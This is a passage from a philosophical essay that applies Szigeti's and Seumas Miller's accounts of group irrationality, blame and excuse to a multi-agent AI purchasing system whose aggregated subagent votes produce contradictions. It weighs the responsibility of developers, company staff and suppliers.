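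Szigeti's conclusion about blame is harder to apply. He holds that either individual members are responsible for a group's irrationality or nobody is. Few people would blame a subagent for repeating a claim from a forged balance sheet, so on his view nobody would be responsible in nearly every case. But the people with the most control over the purchasing system aren't members of it. Seumas Miller's view, which Szigeti mentions, fits this case better. Miller blames whoever chose a flawed decision procedure, whether or not they belong to the group. Szigeti criticises that view as applied to human committees, but their members can reconsider their own votes, whereas a subagent may have no chance to reconsider unless a developer provides one.

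His account of excuses does apply to developers. He excuses people who couldn't reasonably have known how separate judgments would combine. Developers whose systems count subagents' votes can hardly claim this excuse, because the discursive dilemma is well known and they can test for it before the system handles any real suppliers. They have a better excuse when a contradiction depends on hundreds of claims that no available method could have checked in time.

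Who has the duty to repair a contradiction therefore depends on why it went uncorrected. If the system has no means of detecting conflicts, the developers should provide one. If it flagged a conflict for the company's staff to resolve and they ignored the message for a month, they are at fault, or their managers are for giving them no time to read it. A supplier who points out a contradiction has done the company a favour, and the company can't excuse itself by saying that other suppliers should have complained sooner. If nobody was at fault, Szigeti's point about putting right the harm still applies, so a supplier that lost money on a cancelled order may have a claim against the company.
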